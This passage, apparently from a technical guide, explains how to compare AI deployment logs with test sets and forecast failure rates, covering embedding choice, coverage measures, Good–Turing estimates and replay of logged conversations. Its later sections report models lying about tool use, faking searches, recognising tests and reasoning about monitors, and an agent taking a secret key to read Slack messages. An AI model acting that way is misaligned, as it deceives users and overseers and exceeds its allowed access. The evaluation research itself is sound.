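On average, the models lost 73% of head-to-head comparisons against models trained on the shifted data. This does not mean that accuracy fell by 73%, because a model could lose every comparison by a small margin and still answer every question acceptably. The win rate also matters. Across time periods, the models lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%, which is a modest disadvantage.

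The losses across user groups and regions are much larger, which is rather surprising because the models differ only in which 5,000 or 10,000 conversations they were trained on. Better overall data in one group can't explain these losses, because Seegmiller and Preum compared every pair of groups in both directions, which would roughly cancel out such an advantage. Near-duplicates might explain part of the effect. Heavy users often sent the same template with small changes, and the researchers removed only exact repeats, so an oracle may have trained on near copies of the prompts in its evaluation.

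MAUVE did not predict losses well across the three kinds of shift. User groups differed less than time periods did, but their loss rate was twice as high. This comparison is not entirely fair, because the oracles for time trained on all the data up to the evaluation month, including the earlier months that the other model had trained on. Within each kind of shift, however, Seegmiller and Preum found that larger differences tended to go with more losses. For example, prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar, with a MAUVE of 0.54, and models trained on the Tokyo prompts and evaluated on the California prompts lost 77% of comparisons instead of the average 88%.

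The regional score of 0.05 suggests a large difference, but it can't show whether one region's prompts are missing from another's data or only less common there. Language may also explain part of the difference. The researchers kept only prompts classified as English, yet one of their printed examples from Paris is in French. Because they calculated each score from 1,000 prompts per side, a kind of use that makes up 0.1% of traffic would appear about once.

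The researchers had to read prompts to find out what had changed. They picked out the ones least typical of the training data and compared 90 of them with typical ones. Later prompts tended to be longer and to specify a format, while heavy users relied more on templates. They describe this part of the work as exploratory.

The study's main limitation for comparing logs with tests is that it compares deployment with fine-tuning data. As in the experiments on missing combinations, the gap is in what the model learned from, which can make its answers worse in a way that a gap in its tests cannot. The study is good evidence that prompts differ a lot between periods and places, but it does not show how often a model fails on prompts unlike its tests.

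### The embedding decides what counts as near

Distances, classifiers that work from embeddings, MMD and MAUVE all depend on the embedding. Garcia-Lorite and Merino point out that there is no universal way to measure how far apart two prompts are in meaning. Each embedding model gives more weight to some differences than others, and that weighting may not suit a safety test.

Comparing texts by their embeddings can miss negation. "Delete the old backups, but ask me first" and "Delete the old backups, and don't ask me first" share most of their words and have the same topic, so their embeddings may be close together. If developers tested only the first request, the second would then look tested too, even though it calls for different behaviour.

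A change in an assistant's permissions may not appear in the text. "Tidy up my inbox" has the same embedding whether the assistant can only read messages or can also delete them, so the distance between the tested and untested uses is 0. Developers can avoid this by recording permissions in a separate column and searching for the nearest tests only among those with the same permissions. The same approach works for any other factor they can record reliably.

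Embeddings of long inputs can also miss important details. Seegmiller and Preum embed a prompt by averaging the model's internal activity over all its tokens. If someone attaches a 100,000-token contract to a 20-token instruction, the instruction makes up 0.02% of the tokens averaged, so the embedding will mostly describe the contract. Embedding the instruction and the attachment separately may be better.

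Some embedding models are trained to place translations close together. This helps group topics across languages, but it would make an untested Spanish question look tested if the tests included the English version.

Developers can check an embedding before relying on it by writing some pairs of prompts that differ in one important way, such as a negation or a larger sum of money, and other pairs that differ only in wording or spelling. If the important changes don't produce larger distances than the unimportant ones, the embedding is unsuitable for finding gaps of that kind. A classifier trained on such pairs may do better, or developers may need to record the difference in its own column.

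### Coverage measured inside the network

Other researchers have tried to measure coverage from a model's internal activity, much as software developers measure which lines of code their tests execute. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons (its basic computing units) whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test. To compare tests with logs, developers could count the neurons that logged inputs activate but the tests do not.

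The results depend heavily on the network and the threshold. In *DeepXplore*, 10,000 handwritten digits activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all neurons.

The larger problem is that tests with higher neuron coverage don't seem to find more faults. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated 2,095 sets of tests for eight image-recognition and driving models. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and the number of faults found, while 33 showed a negative one. Raising coverage also tended to make the test images less realistic. These are correlations for images altered to cause errors, so they don't rule out every use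 of neuron coverage.

The evidence for language models is similar. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested several coverage measures on models including BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMa. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise. The measures were better at detecting variety, and tracked the range of categories in a test set in 30 of 33 configurations. They may therefore help developers spot repetitive test sets, but embeddings can do this more easily.

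Newer measures also have faults. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines one based on the variance of neurons' outputs. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100, but adding tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so coverage falls even though the developers ran more tests. The measure's inventors proposed updating the value only when it rises. The result then depends on the order of the tests, and Kim and colleagues found differences of up to 10.42%.

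*Surprise adequacy* measures how far a network's internal activity on an input differs from its activity on the training data. Kim (2018) proposed it in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* for choosing test inputs, which should be somewhat but not extremely surprising. Chandrasekaran and colleagues object that it ignores the model's deployment environment and requires a lot of computation with large training sets. Developers could address both objections by measuring the distance from logged inputs to the tests rather than to the training data. The measure would then be a nearest-test distance with the model's own activity as the embedding.

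A more recent approach gives readable results. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate concepts, most of which can be described briefly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found that ten common benchmarks together lacked 314 concepts, about 1% of the total. Several of these concerned law or the assistant's own instructions.

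They compared the benchmarks with the full list of concepts, which has the same drawback as a list of all possible combinations. Running the log through the same autoencoder would narrow the list to concepts that occur in use but not in the tests. It would still miss any difference that the autoencoder has not learned to represent.

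## Estimating the untested share and the risk it carries

In the support assistant's log, 3,000 of the 100,000 conversations fall in cells with no tests, so the untested share is 3.0%. If these conversations are a random, independent sample of how people use the assistant, the 95% confidence interval for an untested share *u* in a log of *n* conversations is

*u* ± 1.96 × √(*u*(1 − *u*) / *n*)

or about 2.9% to 3.1%. The interval is narrow because the log is large, but it allows only for chance in which conversations the log contains. It doesn't allow for wrong labels or for customers whose conversations are missing.

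It also depends heavily on the conversations being independent, and those from the same customer usually aren't. If 1,000 customers had 100 conversations each, with a correlation of 0.5 within each customer, the log would provide only as much information as about 1,980 independent conversations, and the interval would be about 2.2% to 3.8%.

The definition of "tested" matters even more. Requiring 59 tests per cell instead of one raises the untested share to 4.0%, which is outside even the wider interval. Collecting more logs won't show which figure is right, because the two figures measure different things. A team should report the minimum number of tests per cell next to the share, and perhaps report the share for several minimums. For the support assistant, the share is 3.0% for any minimum from 1 to 5 tests, and 4.0% for any minimum from 6 to 59.

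### Conditions that the log does not contain yet

Every conversation with the support assistant falls in one of 27 cells. A team that records 20 factors has far more possible conditions than conversations, so the next user may well produce one that the log doesn't contain. The probability of this is the *missing mass*. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it while working on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953. The *Good–Turing estimate* is

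*M* = *f*₁ / *n*

where *f*₁ is the number of conditions that occur exactly once in the sample and *n* is the sample size. If a random sample of 10,000 independent sessions contains 420 conditions that occur once, the chance that the next session falls in a new condition is about 4.2%.

*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) gives a simple explanation of why this works. If we remove one session from the sample, its condition will be missing from the other 9,999 only if it occurred just once in the full sample. That is true of 420 of the 10,000 sessions, which suggests that the next session has about a 4.2% chance of having a new condition.

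Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, compare several intervals for the estimate. The simplest 95% interval is

*M* ± 1.96 × √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂) / *n*

where *f*₂ is the number of conditions that occur exactly twice. If there are 150 of these, the interval is about 3.7% to 4.7%. The formula breaks down when rare conditions are few. If no condition occurs once or twice, it gives exactly 0%, with no uncertainty at all. When the square root is below 2, Chang and colleagues switch to an interval based on the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. With no conditions that occur once, its upper limit for 10,000 sessions is about 0.04%. This combination did well in their simulations, although no method works for every possible pattern of use. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes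 that without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator is certain to become accurate, relative to the missing mass itself, as the sample grows.

The untested share already allows for conditions missing from the log, because the log is a sample and its untested conditions represent those it missed. Adding the missing mass would count those conditions twice. Missing mass becomes useful once the team starts writing tests from the log. If the team adds enough tests for every untested condition in the log, the untested share of that log falls to 0%, but the next session can still fall in a condition that is in neither the log nor the original tests. To estimate this probability, the team can count only the conditions that occur once in the log and had no tests beforehand. If there were 350 of these, the new tests would still leave about 3.5% of future use untested.

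### When the Good–Turing estimate fails

The estimate applies to a random sample of use, not to tests that someone chose. A team that wrote one test for each of 500 conditions would get an estimate of 100%, and a team that wrote two for each would get 0%, regardless of what users do. Conversations that developers picked from a log because they looked strange have the same problem.

Even a random sample can only support conclusions about the source it came from. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applies these methods to *fuzzers*, programs that test software by generating millions of inputs. He points out that the statistics hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. Similarly, a sample of consumer chats gives no estimate for business customers who use the API.

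Repetition makes the estimate too low. If one customer sends the same unusual request four times, *f*₁ no longer includes its condition, even though no other customer has produced it. Pananjady and colleagues construct a sequence in which each record usually repeats the one before. Conditions missing from the sample hold at least 75% of the probability, but the Good–Turing estimate averages 25% or less. They correct this by ignoring a record's neighbours when they check whether its condition appears elsewhere.

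When checking whether a session's condition appears elsewhere in the log, it makes sense to ignore other sessions from the same customer. Suppose that, besides the 420 conditions that occur once, 90 conditions each occur in four sessions from a single customer. Then 780 sessions (420 + 360) have a condition that no other customer produced, and the estimate for a session from a new customer is 7.8% instead of 4.2%.

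Splitting conditions too finely raises the estimate of the untested share. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) counts paraphrases as separate items, which creates extra items that occur once, so it treats its estimates as upper bounds. Labelling errors can also raise the estimate when they put an ordinary session in a condition of its own.

### Blind-spot mass

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend missing mass to conditions with too few examples. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of condition *x* in use and *N*(*x*) is the number of examples of it, the blind-spot mass for a minimum of *τ* examples is

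*B*(*τ*) = the sum of *P*(*x*) over all conditions with *N*(*x*) < *τ*

This is the untested share if *N*(*x*) comes from the tests and *P*(*x*) from the log. For the support assistant, *B*(1) is 3% and *B*(59) is 4%.

Pal and colleagues take both quantities from a single public dataset, PAMAP2. They divided recordings of two people wearing motion sensors into 1,533 five-second windows. With only the activity recorded, there were 14 conditions. Adding the sensor's tilt raised this to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. Blind-spot mass rose each time, as it does when a team splits the cells of a test table.

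The paper's headline figure, that about 95% of use falls in conditions with fewer than five examples, comes from two other datasets. One has 1,674 windows from other wearable sensors, with more finely divided conditions, and the other has 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis code. Both gave 94.9%, and the paper treats this agreement as evidence of a general property of deployed machine learning.

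The agreement is weak evidence because the result depends heavily on how finely the researchers divide the conditions. A condition below the threshold has at most four windows, so the 78 conditions in PAMAP2 could put at most 312 of its 1,533 windows, or 20%, in the blind spot. In the dataset with 1,674 windows, putting 95% of them in the blind spot takes nearly 400 conditions, although the dataset has only 12 activities. In the hospital data, 94.9% means that only 14 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis code that occurred at least five times. A larger sample would probably contain many more examples of the same codes.

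The paper presents blind-spot mass as a Good–Turing method, but calculates its results from *plug-in frequencies*, which set a condition's probability equal to its share of the sample. Conditions that are absent from the sample therefore get a probability of zero, and *B*(1) is always 0%. Good–Turing estimates for each count would add 5*f*₅/*n* to *B*(5), where *f*₅ is the number of conditions that occur exactly five times. This addition can't lower the 95% figure. However, both methods also need a sample that resembles real use. Falls make up 244 of the 1,674 sensor windows, or about 15%, which is presumably much more than the share of time that wearers spend falling.

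Pal and colleagues also derive what they call an accuracy ceiling:

accuracy = (1 − *B*) × accuracy in supported conditions + *B* × accuracy in blind conditions

This is true of any way of dividing use in two, so it sets no limit unless something limits accuracy in the blind part. If *B* is 95% and accuracy in supported conditions is 99%, overall accuracy could be anywhere from about 5% to nearly 100%.

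### From the untested share to a failure rate

The same equation works for failures, and gives a useful range when the untested share is small. If *f* is the failure rate in tested conditions and *g* is the rate in untested ones, the overall failure rate is

(1 − *u*) × *f* + *u* × *g*

Suppose the support assistant fails in 0.5% of uses in tested conditions. If 3% of all uses are in untested conditions, tested uses contribute 0.97 × 0.5%, or 0.485 percentage points, to the overall failure rate. The overall rate is then between 0.485%, if untested uses never fail, and 3.485%, if they always do.

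| Failure rate in untested conditions | Overall failure rate | Share of all failures from untested use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.485% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 3% |
| 5% | 0.635% | 24% |
| 20% | 1.085% | 55% |
| 100% | 3.485% | 86% |

Comparing logs with tests doesn't show which row is right. To find out, developers have to measure the failure rate in the untested cells, for example by rerunning logged inputs.

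The range also assumes that the 0.5% failure rate from testing holds in real use. It will only if the tests in each cell resemble what users do there and the team weights each cell's failure rate by its share of the log. The 0.5% is also subject to sampling error. If it came from 10 failures in 2,000 tests, its 95% interval would be about 0.24% to 0.92%, and using the higher figure would raise the upper limit from 3.485% to about 3.9%. If the graders also missed some failures, the true limit would be even higher.

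### Stopping untested use before it fails

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues use a similar range in an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Their example is a car that recognises stop signs on German public roads. The car may miss at most 0.2% of signs without giving a warning, and they want 99.99% confidence that it meets this target.

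The car may sometimes leave the conditions it was built for, perhaps by crossing into France. Kläs and colleagues assume that it then misses every sign, because nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside its scope. Each further piece of evidence changes the miss rate that the tests have to establish:

| Assumption added at each step | Highest acceptable miss rate within scope |
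|---|---|
| The car never leaves its scope | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of use is out of scope | 0.15% |
| A monitor catches 30% of missed signs within scope | 0.21% |
| A location check catches 49.5% of out-of-scope use | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

In the first row, tests on 100,000 images with stop signs could include at most 148 misses. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that a 0.1% error rate in the labels can cancel the whole benefit of the monitor and the location check.

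For the support assistant, the relevant part of their formula is

overall failure rate ≤ (1 − *u*) × *f* + *u* × (1 − *d*)

where *d* is the share of untested use that a detector catches and stops safely. If *d* is 80%, only 0.6% of all use is both untested and undetected. Even if all of it fails, the overall failure rate is at most 0.485% + 0.6%, or 1.085%. This limit depends on several assumptions:

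- Tested conditions fail 0.5% of the time in real use, as they did in the tests.
- The untested share stays at 3%. Kläs and colleagues let their out-of-scope share grow over time, because roads and signs change. Before release they would estimate it from earlier data and cautious expert judgement, whereas a team with a log can measure it again each month.
- The detector really catches 80% of untested use. It doesn't matter which 20% it misses, because the formula assumes that all of it fails.
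- Stopping a conversation is safe. Passing a customer to a member of staff may be, but refusing to cancel a stolen card is a failure in itself.

The detection rate is the hardest of these to justify. Kläs and colleagues recommend using advanced detectors, such as those that measure how unusual an input is, but advise against relying on a precise detection rate in a safety argument. Developers can measure such a detector's false alarms on ordinary inputs, but not its detection rate, because they have no representative sample of out-of-scope inputs. Simple checks are easier to defend. A car's GPS position shows whether it is in Germany, and a program can check exactly how long a conversation is and whether the assistant has write access, though spotting an untested language still depends on the labeller.

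False alarms don't change the limit, but they interrupt users' conversations. If the detector also stopped 5% of tested use, then out of every 100,000 conversations it would interrupt 4,850 tested ones to stop 2,400 untested ones.

### Tracking new conditions each week

An untested share measured in one month can be out of date by the next, so developers need to keep checking for new conditions. With the factors and bins fixed, they can do this every week:

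1. Count the sessions and the conditions that appear for the first time.
2. Calculate the share of that week's sessions that fall in conditions absent from all earlier weeks.
3. Compare this share with the Good–Turing estimate from the end of the previous week.
4. Plot the total number of conditions found so far against the total number of sessions.

The plot is a *discovery curve*. Its horizontal axis shows sessions instead of dates because a quiet holiday week brings fewer new conditions even if nothing else has changed.

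The third step checks the estimate against the next week's sessions. If the estimate was 4.2% and 9% of those sessions fall in new conditions, either use has changed or the sessions were not independent. Chang and colleagues made a similar check by splitting two celebrities' tweets at random into halves and using one half to predict how many words in the other would be new. They found more new words than predicted, and suggest this is because some names and topics are popular only briefly. Repetition within a tweet might also explain the difference, since a name that appears twice in one tweet no longer counts as occurring once, which would lower the prediction.

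The time since the last new condition is a poor substitute. Böhme ran a fuzzer on an image-processing library and recorded each new path that an input took through the program:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Inputs so far | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths that occurred once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |

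The Good–Turing estimate shows that new paths had become about nine times rarer, although the time since the last discovery suggested that they had become more common.

Developers can also predict how many new conditions further use will bring. If the next sample is *r* times the size of the current one, the *Good–Toulmin estimate* is

*r*·*f*₁ − *r*²·*f*₂ + *r*³·*f*₃ − …

where *f*₃ is the number of conditions that occur three times, and so on. Suppose the 10,000 sessions contain 420 conditions that occur once, 150 that occur twice, 80 that occur three times and 50 that occur four times. For another 5,000 sessions, *r* is 0.5 and the terms are 210 − 37.5 + 10 − 3.1, which gives about 180 new conditions. For another 30,000 sessions, the terms are 1,260 − 1,350 + 2,160 − 4,050, and the result is useless. For this reason, Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, recommends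 the estimate only for samples up to the size of the original. Other methods reach somewhat further, but long-range predictions need an assumption about how common the rarest conditions are.

Predictions also fail when the source of the data changes. Ten minutes into Böhme's run on the image-processing library, his method predicted that the fuzzer would reach 71.7% of the program's statements by the fifteenth minute, but it reached 83.3%. The fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, so its chances of finding more can suddenly improve. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this problem *adaptive bias*. People who use chatbots adapt too, for example when someone shares a clever prompt and thousands of others try it.

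A flattening discovery curve is good evidence that new combinations of the recorded factors are becoming rare in the kind of use the log covers. But the curve may flatten only because the factors are coarse. The support assistant's curve can never go above 27, however varied its conversations become. A curve can also be completely flat while people keep using the system in untested ways. If the assistant's users stayed within the same 12 cells in the same proportions, the curve would stop rising, but 3% of their conversations would still be untested.

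A flat curve also doesn't limit how often a language model fails, because the model can give a wrong answer in a condition that has already occurred thousands of times. For ordinary software, *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) treats the chance that the next test input covers new code as an upper bound on the chance that it reveals a bug, but that bound doesn't carry over to language models. A curve that has been flat for months can also start rising again within a day if the company connects the assistant to a new tool or begins selling in another country.

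## Rerunning logged inputs to measure behaviour

The support assistant's overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.485% to 3.485%, because nobody knows how often it fails in the cells that have no tests. The log contains 3,000 real conversations from those cells, and developers can turn them into tests by *replay*, which has four steps:

1. Sample user messages from the log, and keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message.
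2. Delete everything after that message, including the reply the customer received.
3. Have the model write a new reply with the same system prompt, tools and settings as in deployment.
4. Grade the new reply.

If the log already holds replies from the same version of the model, developers can grade those instead of replaying the inputs. Replay is most useful for a new version, which hasn't answered any customers yet. Developers can also replay an input several times to measure how often a version fails on it.

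The result depends heavily on the grader. As with labels for rare conditions, an automated grader's false alarms can outnumber the real failures, so a person should read the flagged replies and a sample of the unflagged ones.

### Uniform and aimed samples

In a uniform sample, every logged conversation is equally likely to be selected. The failure rate in the sample estimates the overall rate without cells or labels, and the sample may include failures nobody thought to look for. But it consists mostly of common uses. A uniform sample of 1,200 conversations from the support assistant's log would include about 36 from the untested cells, and only about six from each of the two smallest. Getting 300 from each of those two would take about 60,000 replays.

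Developers can instead aim the sample at the untested cells. Suppose they replay one reply from each of 300 conversations per cell, again 1,200 in total:

| Untested cell | Share of traffic | Failures in 300 replays | Failure rate | Added to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, medium, read-only | 1.2% | 0 | 0% | 0 points |
| Spanish, short, write | 0.5% | 3 | 1% | 0.005 points |
| English, long, write | 0.8% | 15 | 5% | 0.040 points |
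| Other language, short, no tools | 0.5% | 6 | 2% | 0.010 points |

The last column is each cell's failure rate multiplied by its share of traffic, and its values add up to 0.055 percentage points. The tested cells contribute 0.485 points, so the estimated overall failure rate is 0.54%, far below the earlier upper limit of 3.485%.

The weighting is essential because the replays come from rare conditions with more failures. If the developers added the replays to their original tests without weighting, the 10 failures in 2,000 tests would become 34 in 3,200. That is a failure rate of 1.06%, about twice the weighted estimate.

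The estimate still has sampling error, since zero failures in 300 replays are consistent with a true rate of up to 1%. But even if all four cells were at their 95% upper bounds, they would add only about 0.105 percentage points, for a total of 0.59%. Most of the remaining uncertainty is in the tested cells, where 10 failures in 2,000 tests give a wide confidence interval. The next replays would probably be more useful there, and they would also show whether the original tests resemble what customers do.

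Developers can also choose to replay the conversations most likely to cause trouble. OpenAI describes a method called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out valuable conversations for safety evaluation. To estimate an overall rate from such a sample, developers must weight each replay by the inverse of its chance of selection. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*, and ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares it with other methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs.

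The correction can't account for conversations that had no chance of selection, and it is unreliable when the chance is very small. If a conversation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection and the replay fails, that one failure counts as 1,000 failures.

### How well does replay predict real failure rates?

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested replay on four of OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, reran them with a newer one, and forecast how often the newer model would misbehave. They then compared the forecasts with its behaviour in real conversations after release.

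The researchers used data from about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, with users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They removed identifying details and excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. Their results therefore apply mainly to consumers' text conversations, and replay might work less well for business customers or long documents.

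They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment, and nine covered conduct such as inventing tool results. GPT-5 Thinking graded the final reply in each conversation, both in the replays and in real use, so the "observed" rates also depend on a grader.

The researchers compared replay with two simpler forecasts. One used OpenAI's challenging prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These prompts covered nine of the content categories. The other assumed that every rate would be the same as the previous model's.

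Replay was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Across three releases, the rates for those nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the prompts could not predict a change. Without those three cases, replay would score 9 out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 out of 10. Across all 20 categories, replay correctly predicted the direction of changes this large 84% of the time.

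Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. Over 60 forecasts, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might produce a forecast of 15 or 6.7.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some categories are over 100 times as common as others and tend to stay that way. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for reusing the rates of GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study.

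| Category, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 observed | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The replay forecast for this behaviour was 21 times too low, while using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been only about 3 times too low. For lying about tools, replay correctly forecast a large increase that could not have been predicted from the previous rate.

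To compare the methods formally, the researchers scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed count. If the forecast rate is *p* and *K* of *N* replies show the behaviour, the score is

−(*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)) / *N*

and a lower score is better. For GPT-5.4, replay scored better than the previous rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66). The large errors on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed the success on lying about tools.

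Replay predicted the new rate more accurately than the previous rate did in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Grouping the categories this way favours replay in the first group, because the previous rate is always wrong there by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers can't know before release which categories will change that much, so they can't use this grouping to decide when to trust replay.

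Williams and colleagues registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They improved the replay software after the model came out and registered a second set on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the observed rates until the next day, so they could not have adjusted the forecasts to fit. Even so, only the first set shows what the method could do before release, and it did not significantly beat the previous rates (*p* = 0.64) or the challenging prompts (*p* = 0.13).

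The second set scored better than the challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.047). That figure includes a correction the researchers made after seeing the results, so they do not treat it as confirmation, even though the correction helped the challenging prompts.

Replay can also uncover kinds of failure that nobody is measuring yet. The researchers later ran an automated audit on replays with GPT-5.1 and found calculator hacking, which that model had introduced. This is encouraging, but calculator hacking is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers take this as evidence that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, assuming that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times.

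### Changed inputs or an unfaithful environment

A forecast can be wrong because users ask the new model different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Let *A* be its failure rate when replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, *B* its rate when replayed on its own, and *C* the rate observed in real use. Then

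*A* / *C* = (*A* / *B*) × (*B* / *C*)

The ratio *A*/*B* measures the effect of changed inputs, because the model and the replay software are the same in both. The ratio *B*/*C* measures the effect of the environment, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same. The two errors can partly or fully cancel. If *A*/*B* is 2 and *B*/*C* is 0.5, the forecast is right even though each part is off by a factor of two.

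The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, no category's forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they ran the model through different software from what served real users, and they say they have since fixed this.

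Any team with a log can make the same check before relying on replay, by replaying the current version on its logged conversations and comparing the failure rate with that of the replies customers received. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, the team should fix the environment before trusting forecasts for a new version.

Replaying recent logs probably reduces the error caused by changes in inputs. Williams and colleagues found that a typical misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. When OpenAI later replayed recent GPT-5.4 traffic before releasing GPT-5.5, it warned that the results reflected one point in time.

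### Can models tell that a replay is a test?

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. To measure how easily a model can tell tests from real use, Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete conversations as one or the other. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the conversations in each group of traditional tests. These groups included coding tasks, a mathematics competition, and scenarios designed to reveal scheming.

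The classifier relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to write a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations it labelled as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

A model might recognise a test when asked but not think about it otherwise, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The model explicitly mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests. It reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76% of traditional tests. On all three measures, the rate for replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

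This is strong evidence that ordinary chat replays were much harder for GPT-5.2 to recognise as tests than traditional tests were. It doesn't show that the same is true of newer models or of agents, whose replays have to imitate much more than a conversation.

### Replaying agents

If developers replay a long conversation in which the support assistant has write access, the assistant might issue a customer a second refund. An untried model shouldn't act on live systems, but the replay will be unrealistic if its tools don't work. Williams and colleagues handled this by having another language model, the *tool simulator*, write the response to each tool call. They tried it on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI's own employees, which GPT-5.4 had originally carried out, and gave the simulator four kinds of help:

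- **The original run.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the recorded result, including any errors.
- **The files as they were at the time.** The simulator can run commands on a copy of the code in an isolated environment.
- **A database of earlier tool calls and responses.** This shows what a given tool usually returns.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up information without changing anything.

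To check the realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to a task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the ending was simulated without the extra help, and 49.5% of the time when it was simulated with all four kinds, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The result applies only to this judge, and the researchers had tuned the prompts of both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds. A simulation can also look realistic and still change how often the model misbehaves. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates in these replays were only just within the margin of error of its rates in real use. The original run is also less useful when the new model takes a very different approach from the old one.

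OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more recent use of the method, in which OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor checked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 34 tasks for Astra (0.063%) and 73 for Sol (0.135%). If the flags are independent, chance would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times. In one flagged task, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

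However, these replays were easier to recognise. A judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol picked Astra's simulated run as the real one 42.6% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original runs, though the original runs came from several models and so aren't directly comparable. After OpenAI removed every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check can't remove cases in which the awareness didn't appear in the model's written reasoning.

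### Public conversations instead of private logs

Researchers without access to a company's logs can replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the results with real use of each model. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of OpenAI's recent logs. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

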